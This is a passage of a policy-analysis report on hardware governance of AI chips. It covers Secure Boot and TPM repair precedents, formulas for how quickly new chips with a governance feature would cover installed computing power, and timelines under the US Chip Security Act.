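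Microsoft released the first version of these protections in May 2023 with the block off by default. It planned to make the block mandatory in early 2024, but postponed this until at least January 2026. System Center Dudes still warns administrators not to stop after installing the new certificate, because a PC that trusts the 2011 certificate remains vulnerable to BlackLotus. Certified PCs have checked bootloader signatures since 2012, but 15 years after the specification, many may still accept a bootloader that Microsoft knows is unsafe.

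### Replacing the 2011 certificates

Microsoft had to replace the 2011 Secure Boot certificates anyway because they expired on June 24, June 27 and October 19, 2026, according to the blog post *Secure Boot Certificate Expiration 2026*. Cybersecurity Dive puts the number of affected devices at more than one billion.

A PC with expired certificates still starts, and Secure Boot still blocks the threats already on its forbidden list. But Microsoft can no longer sign new entries for that list with its expired key, so a PC without the replacement may miss future blocks (Windows Report's *Microsoft Clarifies June 2026 Secure Boot Deadline as Certificate Expiration Nears*). A PC without the replacement also cannot install new versions of the Windows bootloader.

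A task in Windows runs every 12 hours and makes the replacement on PCs that Microsoft or an administrator has selected. Microsoft describes four steps, each of which must succeed before the next begins:

1. Windows adds the new certificate for its own bootloader to the accepted list.
2. If the PC accepted other companies' software under the 2011 certificate, Windows adds two new ones, for bootloaders and for add-in card drivers.
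3. Windows adds Microsoft's new key exchange key.
4. After a restart, Windows installs a bootloader signed under the new certificate.

The PC maker, which usually holds the platform key, must approve the third step. If the maker no longer supports the model, the owner may be unable to complete the change.

Microsoft created the new Secure Boot certificates in 2023 and published its guide for organizations in June 2025, a year before the first of the old ones expired. Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026) reports that PC makers put the new certificates into almost all machines they shipped in 2025. If sales were steady and PCs lasted five years, machines sold since January 2025 made up about 30 percent of those in use in June 2026, and most of the rest would have needed an update.

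Microsoft sorted those older PCs into groups by manufacturer, motherboard, firmware version and other details. It marked a group as safe only after enough PCs in it had updated without a failure. This caution makes sense because a fault in 1 percent of a billion PCs would affect 10 million. Microsoft didn't turn the update on for most supported PCs until June 2026, about two weeks before the first certificate expired.

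Nobody has published a count of the PCs that completed the Secure Boot certificate update. On June 24, Microsoft's *Best practices for deploying Secure Boot certificate updates* (2026) said only that "many" individuals and organizations had done so. *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* (Maldonado, 2026) confirmed in October that all the 2011 certificates had expired.

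The known failures come mostly from support pages and individual reports:

- The June update left some HP and Dell PCs unable to start or stuck asking for their disk-recovery key, according to AllThings.How. Two PCs of the same model could behave differently.
- A writer for Windows Latest (2026) replaced a motherboard after its firmware would not accept the change.
- In a discussion opened by Pearl-Angeles (2026), an administrator reported that about 5 percent of the organization's PCs had received only two of three certificates.
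- Some virtual machines on Microsoft's Hyper-V could not add the new key exchange key until both the virtual machine and its host had a fix from March or April 2026. A similar problem on Microsoft's Azure cloud was still open in July (Microsoft's *Known issues and resolutions for Secure Boot certificates updates* (2026)).
- Microsoft paused the update on other PCs with faulty firmware. Older ones may never receive it, as Pureinfotech's *Microsoft pauses Secure Boot certificate updates on some Windows 11 PCs* notes.

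PCs running unsupported versions of Windows do not get the certificates through Windows Update. On Linux, Ubuntu's developers had to bring a newer update program to old releases because the existing one could not install the new certificates (*fwupd backports for KEK and db updates*).

### How the repairs compare

| Case | Maker learned of the problem | Public disclosure | Fix available | Block on unrepaired devices or software | Known uptake |
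|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA in TPMs | February 2017 | October 2017, after 8 months | By October 2017, within 8 months | None across the industry | No count |
| ROCA in Estonian cards | February 2017; Estonia learned in August | October 2017 | By early November 2017, about 2 months after Estonia learned | November 3, 2017 | 43% after 5 weeks |
| TPM-Fail, Intel | February 2019 | November 2019, after 9 months | November 2019, after 9 months | None across the industry | No count |
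| TPM-Fail, STMicroelectronics | May 2019 | November 2019, after 6 months | September 2019, after 4 months; PC makers' updates followed in or after November | None across the industry | No count |
| BootHole | Before July 2020 | July 2020 | July 2020 | August 2022 through Windows Update, after about 2 years | No count |
| BlackLotus | By January 2022 | January 2022 for the original flaw | January 2022 | Optional from May 2023; still a separate step for administrators in 2026 | No count |
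| 2011 certificates | Expiry dates fixed in 2011 | Does not apply | New certificates in 2023 | None; PCs with expired certificates still start | "Many" by June 2026, with no count |

Estonia is the only case with a public measure of uptake, and it had unusual advantages. One government issued the cards, knew who held them and could suspend them all in one night. Estonia's repair, the fastest in the table, is therefore a poor guide to how long it would take to repair chips owned by thousands of companies.

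### What made repair possible, and what it cost

Updatable firmware let owners keep their Infineon and STMicroelectronics TPMs. It also gave whoever holds the signing key lasting power over the device, so a thief who obtained the key could install firmware that removes the protection. Owners also depend on the service that delivers the updates. The Linux Vendor Firmware Service has delivered about 135 million updates from some 140 manufacturers and withdraws any update that fails more than 1 percent of the time. Yet its maintainer told Open Source Security (2025) that "if I get hit by a bus, the whole ecosystem falls apart". Microsoft's delivery system also needs upkeep, because certificates that PCs use to recognize Windows Update expire in May and June 2027, according to Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026).

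Keys also need to be replaceable, as Intel's Boot Guard shows. Boot Guard checks the first firmware a PC runs, using a fingerprint of the PC maker's key that the maker has burned into the hardware. Some makers' keys have leaked, and Binarly (2025) still found them in new firmware because the fingerprint cannot easily be changed. But even a replaceable key needs a company with the authority to approve the new one, and that company may have stopped supporting the product. It also has to confirm that the new key comes from the right device. Estonians replacing the keys on their ID cards could prove who they were at a police service point, but if an AI chip's only identity key has leaked, its maker cannot verify the chip over a network. The maker would need to give the chip a second, independent key or send someone to inspect it.

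Estonia could act quickly because it had a record of every affected card. No such record existed for Infineon's TPMs, so owners had to test their own keys with tools from the researchers. Microsoft built a partial substitute from diagnostic data, but some organizations do not share that data, so Microsoft tells them to test at least four machines of each type themselves. A register of AI chips would also require owners to reveal what chips they have and where they keep them, which some consider a trade secret.

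Owners have a reason to install a repair if unrepaired devices will be refused, either by the device's own startup checks or by outside services. Secure Boot blocks old software on the PC itself, so a mistake can leave the machine unable to start. In Estonia, the services that check certificates refused unrepaired cards, but the cards still worked as travel documents. A regulator could similarly reject location reports from AI chips with outdated firmware while letting the chips run. Even this could put a cloud company with 100,000 identical chips out of compliance overnight, so the regulator would probably have to allow time for repairs and accept doubtful reports during that period.

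## How fast new AI chips displace old ones in the installed base

If every new AI chip carried a governance feature, the feature would cover half of the world's AI computing power in about nine months and 90 percent in about two and a half years, at the recent pace of sales. A feature added to every new PC would take three years and 5.4 years to reach the same shares, if PCs last six years. The difference comes from rapid growth in AI chip sales, since owners do not seem to discard the chips especially early. Older chips without the feature keep running, and there may be enough of them to do much of the work that a rule is meant to control.

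### Two replacement formulas

Suppose a company has 6,000 PCs that last six years each, so it replaces 1,000 a year. If every new PC has a certain feature, 1,000 PCs have it after one year and 3,000 after three. For a fleet of constant size whose machines last L years, the share with the feature after t years is:

share = t ÷ L

The share reaches half after 3 years and 90 percent after 5.4. It can rise faster only if owners replace their machines sooner.

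In a growing fleet, new chips can outnumber old ones without replacing any. For example, a chipmaker whose sales double every nine months might sell 1 chip, then 2, 4 and 8, for a total of 15. In the next nine months it would sell 16. If those 16 have a new security feature, just over half of all the chips have it. If the 32 chips sold in the following nine months also have it, the share rises to 48 of 63, or 76 percent.

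The general formula follows in four steps:

1. If sales have doubled every d years for a long time, the total ever sold also doubles every d years.
2. Call the total S on the day the first chip with the feature ships. After t years it is S × 2<sup>t/d</sup>.
3. If nobody retires any chips, the original S are still in use and still lack the feature.
4. The share without the feature is therefore S ÷ (S × 2<sup>t/d</sup>), or 2<sup>−t/d</sup>.

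share = 1 − 2<sup>−t/d</sup>

The share is half after one doubling, 75 percent after two and 90 percent after 3.32, because 2<sup>3.32</sup> is about 10.

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, once a feature is in every new chip, it takes 9 months to cover half of all installed computing power, 18 months to cover 75 percent and 30 months to cover 90 percent. If sales had always doubled every two years, reaching 90 percent would take 6.6 years. These figures exclude the years of design work before the feature is in every new chip.

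### If growth speeds up or slows down

Sales grew faster before 2024, roughly sixfold in 2023, so the formula slightly underestimates how much of the stock new chips make up, because fewer old chips remain from earlier years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. A feature in every chip sold that year would have covered two-thirds of the stock by December, while the formula gives 60 percent. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the latest year's growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold, which implies 62 percent coverage and narrows the gap.

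Other estimates of past growth give similar results. Epoch AI earlier found that sales had doubled every seven months since 2022, and its figure for NVIDIA's chips alone since 2019 implies a doubling time of about ten months. At those rates, a feature would take between 23 and 33 months to reach 90 percent of the installed base.

Future growth matters more, and there is reason to expect it to slow. Spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. That June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. If spending stopped growing, the amount of computing power sold would still rise by about 30 percent a year, doubling about every 2.6 years, because a dollar buys about that much more each year.

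The table shows how much a slowdown would matter. The last column assumes that owners retire every chip exactly five years after its sale.

| Sales of computing power | Half covered, no retirements | 90% covered, no retirements | 90% covered, five-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have long doubled every 9 months and continue to | 9 months | 2.5 years | 2.4 years |
| Slow to doubling every 2 years when the feature ships | 11 months | 4.3 years | 3.6 years |
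| Stop growing when the feature ships | 13 months | 9.7 years | 4.4 years |
| Have long doubled every 2 years and continue to | 2 years | 6.6 years | 3.9 years |

A slowdown in sales growth barely changes the time new chips take to reach half of installed computing power. After years of doubling every nine months, all the computing power ever sold equals about 13 months of sales at the current rate, so if sales stayed flat, new chips would make up half the total in about 13 months. If sales instead fell by half and stayed there, reaching half would take a little over two years. The time to reach 90 percent is much less certain, and a regulator who plans on two and a half years is assuming that rapid sales growth continues.

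Chips also take time to install. By Epoch AI's figures, about 16 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running, assuming a three-month installation delay. With that delay, a feature would reach half of working capacity after about 12 months instead of 9.

### Computing power grows faster than the number of chips

An H100 equivalent measures computing power rather than the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, so one of NVIDIA's newer B200s counts as about 2.5 H100s.

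Sales of computing power can grow quickly while the number of chips sold hardly changes. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA sold about 1.07 million data-center GPUs in the third quarter of 2024 and 1.03 million a year later, while the total computing power sold rose from 0.83 million to 2.37 million H100 equivalents.

By late October 2025, about a year after volume shipments began, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips made up 56 percent of the computing power that the company had sold since the start of 2022, but only 27 percent of the chips. Both figures may be slightly low, because NVIDIA's chief executive gave a higher total for Blackwell than Epoch AI had estimated.

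NVIDIA was selling about 4.5 million chips a year in 2025. At that rate, a feature introduced that October would have taken about two years to reach half of its installed chips. It would take less time if unit sales grew. Broadcom, Google's chip partner, shipped 65 percent more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while their computing power doubled.

Which measure to use depends on the rule. Computing power is the better guide to how much AI work the covered chips can do. The number of chips matters more to a customs officer looking for smuggled hardware or an agency keeping a register, because they have to deal with chips individually.

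### New chips that lack the feature

The formulas assume that every new chip has the feature. If only a fraction f of new computing power has it, coverage becomes:

share = f × (1 − 2<sup>−t/d</sup>)

The share of installed computing power that has a feature can never exceed f, the fraction of newly added computing power that has it. NVIDIA's chips account for a little over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power. If only NVIDIA adopted the feature and f were 0.6, the share would take 23 months to reach half and would never reach 90 percent.

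A feature fitted only to chips exported from the United States would cover a smaller share of the installed base. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72 percent of AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the US, so such a feature could cover at most 28 percent of the world's total. It could still cover nearly all new chips in the countries an export rule targets.

About 10 percent of the computing power has gone to China, including chips that China makes itself. Huawei's chips, which would probably lack a feature designed for US rules, supplied about 0.5 million of the roughly 13 million H100 equivalents added worldwide in 2025, or 4 percent. If that share held, f would be at most 0.96, and a feature in all other new chips would take three years to reach 90 percent of the installed base. It would take longer if Huawei's share grew.

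Chipmakers also sell old and new generations side by side, so f starts low and rises. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts Blackwell at about a third of NVIDIA's data-center revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2025. Blackwell reached nearly 70 percent of data-center computing revenue in the next quarter, but sales of the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, then rose again. NVIDIA was still selling Hopper chips in late 2025, three years after the first ones shipped. Broadcom, which oversees production of Google's TPUs, switches more abruptly from one version to the next, though it produces training chips and inference chips at the same time.

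Epoch AI has also estimated how quickly past generations took over NVIDIA's installed computing power:

| Generation | Early share | About a year later | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | 4% in the second quarter of 2020 | 49% in the second quarter of 2021 | 87% in the fourth quarter of 2022 |
| Hopper | 3% in the first quarter of 2023 | 49% in the first quarter of 2024 | 77% in the fourth quarter of 2024 |

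Ampere took two and a half years to go from 4 to 87 percent, close to the 90 percent that the formula gives. The estimates come from a sample covering about a fifth of NVIDIA's data-center revenue, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

By early 2024, chips with Hopper's hardware for confidential computing had reached about half of the computing power in NVIDIA's installed base. If sales had been steady, this would have happened roughly a year later, in April 2025.

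### How long data-center GPUs last

Nobody appears to have published a count of retired AI chips. Epoch AI found estimates of GPU lifespans ranging from three years to more than nine, and generally assumes about five.

The two ends of that range come from records of failures in large computer clusters. Ostrouchov and colleagues (2017) followed 18,688 NVIDIA GPUs in one cluster for six years and found an average of 2.9 years between failures per GPU. Grattafiori and colleagues (2024) reported 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days while training an AI model on 16,384 H100s:

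16,384 × 54 ÷ 268 ≈ 3,300 days

That is about nine years per failure. Operators can repair or restart many failed GPUs, so both figures are better read as minimum lifespans. They measure only when the hardware breaks, but an owner may retire a working chip because a newer one does more with the same electricity.

Owners have a reason to keep older chips in use longer, because hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30 percent in 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center that opened in 2024, and part of its successor. Six years after NVIDIA first shipped the A100, Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) still lists 41,208 of them in the clusters it tracks, compared with 460,904 Hopper GPUs.

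A chip that leaves a large data center may also stay in use elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that resold GPUs contribute less than a twelfth of the total computing power of NVIDIA chips if owners typically sell them after three years. That is too little to change the coverage figures much, but regulators may find chips harder to trace once they are sold to a small company or a foreign broker.

### The computing power that stays uncovered

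A governance feature can reach a 90 percent share while the old chips keep almost all their capacity. Cumulative AI chip sales were 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 and, growing 2.6-fold a year, would reach about 52 million by the end of 2026. If sales keep doubling every nine months, the total would reach about 520 million in mid-2029. If every chip sold from January 2027 has the feature, it would cover 90 percent of that total.

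The other 52 million H100 equivalents were sold before the feature was available. If chips last five years, owners will have retired only those sold before mid-2024, about 4 million. That leaves 48 million, roughly 28 times the 1.7 million that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

One percent of that remainder could train a very large model. The largest training run in Epoch AI's list of key findings, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> a second at the precision commonly used for training. If the chips ran at 40 percent of their peak speed, 480,000 of them would need:

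5 × 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (480,000 × 0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 2.6 million seconds, or 30 days

Someone would have to gather the uncovered chips and connect them with fast networks, which would be hard to hide. Most of these chips would also belong to companies that a government can inspect directly. Five large cloud companies held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they owned the same share of the uncovered chips, other owners would have about 14 million H100 equivalents.

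Because sales have grown so quickly, half of the computing power without the feature would be less than nine months old when the feature shipped. If every chip wore out after five years, the computing power without the feature would take four years and three months to fall by half, and by then the feature would cover about 99 percent of the total. In practice, some chips would fail earlier and others would run for much longer.

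Meanwhile, owners would keep installing chips without the feature. If Huawei kept supplying 4 percent of new computing power, it would add about 19 million H100 equivalents without the feature by mid-2029, far more than owners had retired.

Whether the remaining old chips matter depends on the rule's purpose. The computing power used to train the leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued from Grok 4's release in 2025, the largest training run in mid-2029 would use 625 times as much computing power as Grok 4's, and all 48 million old H100 equivalents would need about six months to complete it. A rule aimed only at the largest models could then largely leave out the old chips. But Epoch AI doubts that this growth can continue without dramatic changes in the economy, and if it slows, the old chips will remain useful for longer.

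A rule meant to stop a particular dangerous use, such as running a model that can help carry out cyberattacks, faces a harder problem because the same uncovered hardware can do more each year. The cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, partly because of better models and software, which also run on old chips. The relevant measure for such a rule is therefore the total amount of uncovered computing power. If the old chips have the necessary circuits, a firmware update could reduce that total sooner than retirement would. An update that owners installed on 80 percent of the old capacity would cut the 48 million to about 10 million.

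## How early AI chip governance features would have to start

A governance feature designed into new AI chips would take roughly 4 to 6.5 years to cover 90 percent of the world's AI computing power. CNAS estimates that the technical work would take 18 months to four years, and new chips would then need about 2.5 years to displace old ones at the recent pace of sales. This total does not include the time needed to activate the feature and fix early flaws. A firmware update could reach existing chips years sooner, but owners could defeat it more easily.

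### Why the published estimates differ

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) is the newest overview, but it takes its timing from the CNAS study. It reports that the study added four years for wide deployment, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. The other estimates mostly cover only the time until the feature is ready.

| Estimate | Feature | Time until ready | Time to spread |
|---|---|---|---|
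| CNAS | Hardened security features in new chips | 18 months to 4 years | 4 more years, according to Ansari |
| Petrie | Licenses in firmware, on existing chips | Under a year at best | Not estimated |
| Petrie | A more secure version in new chips | 2 to 4 years | Not estimated |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | A secure processor added to existing chips | Under 2 years | Not estimated |
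| IAPS | Location checks by response time | 6 months at best | Not estimated |

All of these are expert judgments rather than records of finished projects, and they assume different attackers. CNAS proposes starting with firmware, as an extra precaution on exports to places where smuggling is likely. Tamper-evident chips, which show permanent marks if someone opens them, would come next. They are enough where inspectors can occasionally look at the hardware. Tamper-proof chips, which would reduce the need for inspections, come last and take longest.

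The estimates also assume different designs. Ansari compares three ways to build a meter that counts a chip's calculations, which a regulator could use to check the size of a training run:

- Existing counters. The H100 already counts its calculations, memory traffic and power use. Adapting these counters is the cheapest option, but engineers built them for debugging, and owners can reach them through the firmware.
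- A guarantee processor. This separate chip sits in a tamper-proof enclosure and monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. One enclosure is easier to protect than a whole chip, but an attacker who breaks it defeats the entire system. Nobody has published how much it would slow the AI chip down.
- Thousands of small blocks. Each block checks a license and can switch off part of the chip. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use at most 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but all of them lie exposed on the chip's surface.

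Firmware might be enough for the existing counters, but the small blocks have to be designed into the chip from the start. Ansari rates on-chip metering as still needing research because no working prototype exists. CNAS was more optimistic about its own design and thought that moderate effort could probably fill the gaps in existing chips, though protection against physical attack would be the hard part.

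Four years for deployment seems cautious compared with the 2.5 years used here. If sales of computing power keep doubling every nine months, a feature in every new chip would cover more than 97 percent of installed computing power after four years. But if sales stop growing when the feature ships and chips last five years, reaching 90 percent takes 4.4 years. The whole process would then take 5.9 to 8.4 years, close to the range in Ansari's account.

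It is also unclear whether CNAS's range of 18 months to four years ends with a finished chip or with a tested design ready to go into one. If it ends with a tested design, the feature still has to go through a design freeze and then production. That took an average of 24 months for the hypothetical company that freezes a design every year and sells the chips 18 months later. Adding those 24 months brings the time to 90 percent coverage to between 6 and 8.5 years, even with fast growth.

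### Working backward from January 2031

Suppose a government wants a feature to cover 90 percent of AI computing power by January 2031. The latest starting date is:

latest start = date of need − development time − time to spread

| Route | Development | Time to spread | Total | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware on existing chips | 6 months to 1 year | 1 year (assumed) | 1.5 to 2 years | January to July 2029 |
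| A module added to servers | Up to 2 years | 1 to 2 years (assumed) | 3 to 4 years | January 2027 to January 2028 |
| New silicon | 1.5 to 4 years | 2.5 years | 4 to 6.5 years | July 2024 to January 2027 |

The estimate of one year for firmware to spread assumes a legal requirement or some other strong incentive. NVIDIA's optional monitoring software spread far more slowly. Even a required update would probably not reach most smuggled chips.

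*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a version of the guarantee processor, a module that could save snapshots of an AI chip's memory and control which other chips the chip communicates with. The module's enclosure could destroy the AI chip if someone tampered with it. Manufacturing millions of secure modules, finding the chips and persuading owners to let someone attach a device that can destroy them would probably be harder than supplying the labor to install the modules. If there were 10 million chips, with eight in each server, and each server took two hours, installation would occupy about 1,400 technicians for a year.

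For features that need new silicon, the schedule depends heavily on how much computing power the rule must cover. Half of all computing power would be covered about nine months after the feature was in every new chip, so if a rule needed only half, work on the feature could start 21 months later than the table shows. A rule that applied only to newly exported chips would not have to wait for old chips to go out of use, but it would not cover chips already abroad.

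Activating a feature need not add much time. NVIDIA released its production software for confidential computing 16 months after the first H100 systems, but if such software can be installed on chips already sold, it can arrive while the hardware is still being deployed. A feature that ships switched off would take longer.

Repairs are harder to plan for. The slowest firmware fix for the TPM flaws of 2017 and 2019 took about nine months. Allowing the same time for repairs at the end of the schedule would move the latest start for new silicon to between October 2023 and April 2026, which has already passed. A flaw in the circuits could take far longer to fix. AMD took 34 months to sell a chip that fixed the integrity problem in its first confidential virtual machines. If corrected AI chips took that long to reach the market and another 30 months to spread, the delay would be more than five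 years.

### The deadlines in the Chip Security Act

The first version of the act was much stricter than the one now before Congress. As introduced in May 2025, the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would have required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days. By July 15, a draft substitute, the *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), had extended the deadline to one year. An August 29 amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) kept the longer deadline.

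The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version in March 2026, and Huizenga offered another as an amendment to the annual defense bill in June. The periods below run from enactment unless the table gives a different starting point.

| Requirement | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First security mechanism | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| Duty to report diverted chips or tampering | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year, if Commerce includes it |
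| First assessment of better mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years |
| Requirement to use them | Within 2 years of the assessment, if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment |
| Latest date, counting from the first assessment | 3 years | 4 years | 4 years |

Quoting the March text in a post, Rehman points out that "shall" became "may" in the clause on better mechanisms. Commerce could therefore study stronger protection for two years without then requiring any.

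The first mechanism may not involve the chip. The May 2025 bill required location verification, while the March text calls for a way to tell whether a chip has been illegally diverted. *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms. An attestation here is a company's formal statement that its chips are accounted for, not a message signed by the chip. CBO expected the bill to add work for 10 full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. That would leave the Commerce Department little capacity to inspect data centers itself.

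If the June text became law on December 31, 2026, Commerce would have to report to Congress on possible mechanisms by late July 2027 and propose regulations by late September. The final rule and the first requirement would both be due in December 2027. According to published estimates, a year is long enough for a location check in firmware. The original 180-day deadline would have matched the most optimistic estimate and left no time to test the check on different chips or write the rule.

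The assessment of better mechanisms would follow by December 2028, and Commerce could require them at any time until December 2030. A new AI chip takes from 28 months to almost four years to go from concept to first shipment, which is longer than the two years between those dates. A chipmaker that started a new design only after the assessment would probably miss the deadline, so it would have to start earlier, adapt an existing security block or deliver the feature in firmware. Even if it met the deadline, chips with the feature would not make up 90 percent of exported computing power until about mid-2033, assuming that exports doubled every nine months.

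Huizenga's text also does not apply to chips in the United States, where most AI computing power is. Commerce could waive the requirements if it found that they unduly burdened US competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and that its other export powers could not deal with competition from foreign chips that lack such mechanisms. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

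The House passed its version of the defense bill on July 22, 2026 (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). A few days earlier, Chow had reported on the move to add three export-control measures aimed at China (*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On November 18, Rehman described the Chip Security Act as still under negotiation, with the final text of the defense bill due in December. Political Wire reported that lawmakers were still trying to get a set of chip bills into the package on December 3, so the act's fate was undecided at that point.

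### Can NVIDIA do what the act asks?

NVIDIA belongs to the Semiconductor Industry Association, which called the act's tracking mandates "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster gave a contrary account of the company's private position in an interview in MIT Technology Review. According to Newsroom America, Foster said NVIDIA's representatives had answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

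Foster is a cosponsor of the act, and the association's members sell the chips it would regulate, so neither is neutral. But Foster's account fits the other evidence. Foster, who has designed computer chips, told Reuters before the bill's introduction in 2025 that much of the necessary technology was already in NVIDIA's chips, and independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. Researchers have since demonstrated a simple location check on an H100, and NVIDIA has decided to require its monitoring software at non-US neoclouds. Stanciuc adds that NVIDIA is appointing a compliance chief who will report to both its chief executive and its board.

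The association's objection is stronger if "feasible" means reliable against a smuggler, because NVIDIA's software runs with the customer's cooperation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers extraction of a chip's private keys the main security problem for location checks, and there appears to be no public test of how well NVIDIA's chips would resist it. The association also represents other chipmakers, whose products may have less of the necessary hardware.

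Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027. It would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, and the chip could not connect until the license passed a check. This requirement would be much harder to meet than location reporting, because a fault could stop a legitimate customer's work and smugglers would have a stronger reason to break the system.

### Reasons the wait could be shorter

Many computer makers had to adopt the TPM and Secure Boot, whereas NVIDIA alone supplies a little over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power. CNAS notes that the supply chain for the most advanced chips runs through only a few allied countries, so few governments would have to cooperate. NVIDIA can also build on its existing security hardware and software, as it did when it moved confidential computing from the H100 to Blackwell.

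Political pressure has also grown. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House committee approved the act by voice vote a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting NVIDIA chips to Chinese buyers. Newsroom America's *Nvidia CEO Acknowledges Chip Smuggling to China as Lawmakers Press for Probe* (2026) reports that by early December NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had acknowledged for the first time that the company's chips had been smuggled into China.

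Pressure of this kind can shorten the wait for a law or persuade a company to release software it already has, but it does much less to shorten the time needed to design and test a chip. Even under this pressure, the act's first deadline doubled within about two months of the bill's introduction.

### Reasons it could be longer

Unlike disk encryption or access to Windows 11, a location check offers owners little, and some will see it as a threat. In August 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) covered one such complaint. A commenter there pointed out that if a data center blocks outside connections, a remote control either does nothing or disables the chip. Doing nothing lets a smuggler escape the rule, while disabling the chip would alarm honest customers.

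The closest precedents for a hardware feature that buyers don't want are discouraging. Miners fully defeated NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining within 15 months, and buyers largely ignored the Clipper chip. Neither feature had to withstand a determined foreign government working on the hardware in its own laboratory, as AI chip governance features might.

Ansari argues that the right standard is tamper-evident hardware, which is less demanding than tamper-proof hardware. Nuclear verification uses the same standard, and its inspectors look for signs of interference instead of relying on unbreakable equipment. This would shorten the engineering work, but someone would have to negotiate access for inspectors, hire them and keep track of the chips. A country that refused inspections could tamper with its chips without inspectors seeing the evidence.

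The historical record is also biased toward success. Suppose companies start ten security features, ship five of them after 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 years, and abandon the rest. A study of only the shipped features would find a median of two years. But it took four years for half of all ten to ship, and a planner in the first year could not have known which five would fail. The cases here include some failures, such as Clipper and Microsoft's protected environment for Windows, but nobody has a full list of the features that companies dropped in private.

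These objections affect different parts of the schedule. Because NVIDIA controls its own designs, AI chips with a new feature would first ship after a shorter lead time than in the older cases. But a regulator would have to wait longer than in those cases before it could rely on what a chip reports, because owners would resist the feature and governments would attack it.

### Starting early or waiting

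The argument for starting early is that chips sold in the meantime will lack the feature. If sales keep doubling every nine months, the amount of computing power without it will too, growing from about 52 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 to 104 million by autumn 2027. If chipmakers had begun when CNAS published its study in January 2024, a feature would have reached 90 percent of computing power sometime between January 2028 and July 2030. If they begin in January 2027, it would reach that share between January 2031 and July 2033.

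Ansari adds that governments can require features in nearly all advanced chips only while a few companies and countries control their manufacture, and expects that opportunity to shrink over about the same period that development and deployment would take. Chinese suppliers provided only about 4 percent of the computing power added in 2025, so the opportunity was still fairly large, but a feature that arrived after their share had grown would cover a smaller share of the world's new chips.

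There are also good reasons to wait. Nobody knows exactly what chips will need to verify under a future rule or treaty, and a wrong choice in silicon lasts, as the early TPM's hash function did. A governance feature could introduce new security weaknesses, and the May 2025 bill directed Commerce to study that risk along with any loss of performance. Foreign customers might switch to suppliers whose chips lack the feature. More efficient algorithms and training spread over many small sites could also make chip-based rules less useful, as Ansari acknowledges.

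A government that waits could still run checks in the meantime. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if countries let them into their data centers. But it also lists tracking existing chips, and secure processors like the one in the module, among the projects that have to start early.

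Most arguments for waiting concern the rule, much of which a chipmaker can leave to firmware. The circuits needed to support that firmware are more predictable. A unique key, a signature check and the other two parts that let a chip accept later firmware features would serve almost any of these proposals, and they also protect ordinary customers. Strong physical protection is a harder choice because it costs more and few customers need it. CNAS suggests that the government encourage such work by promising chipmakers easier exports if they build a specified set of security features. To influence a particular chip, the promise would have to come before the company chose that chip's features, about two to four years before the first sale.
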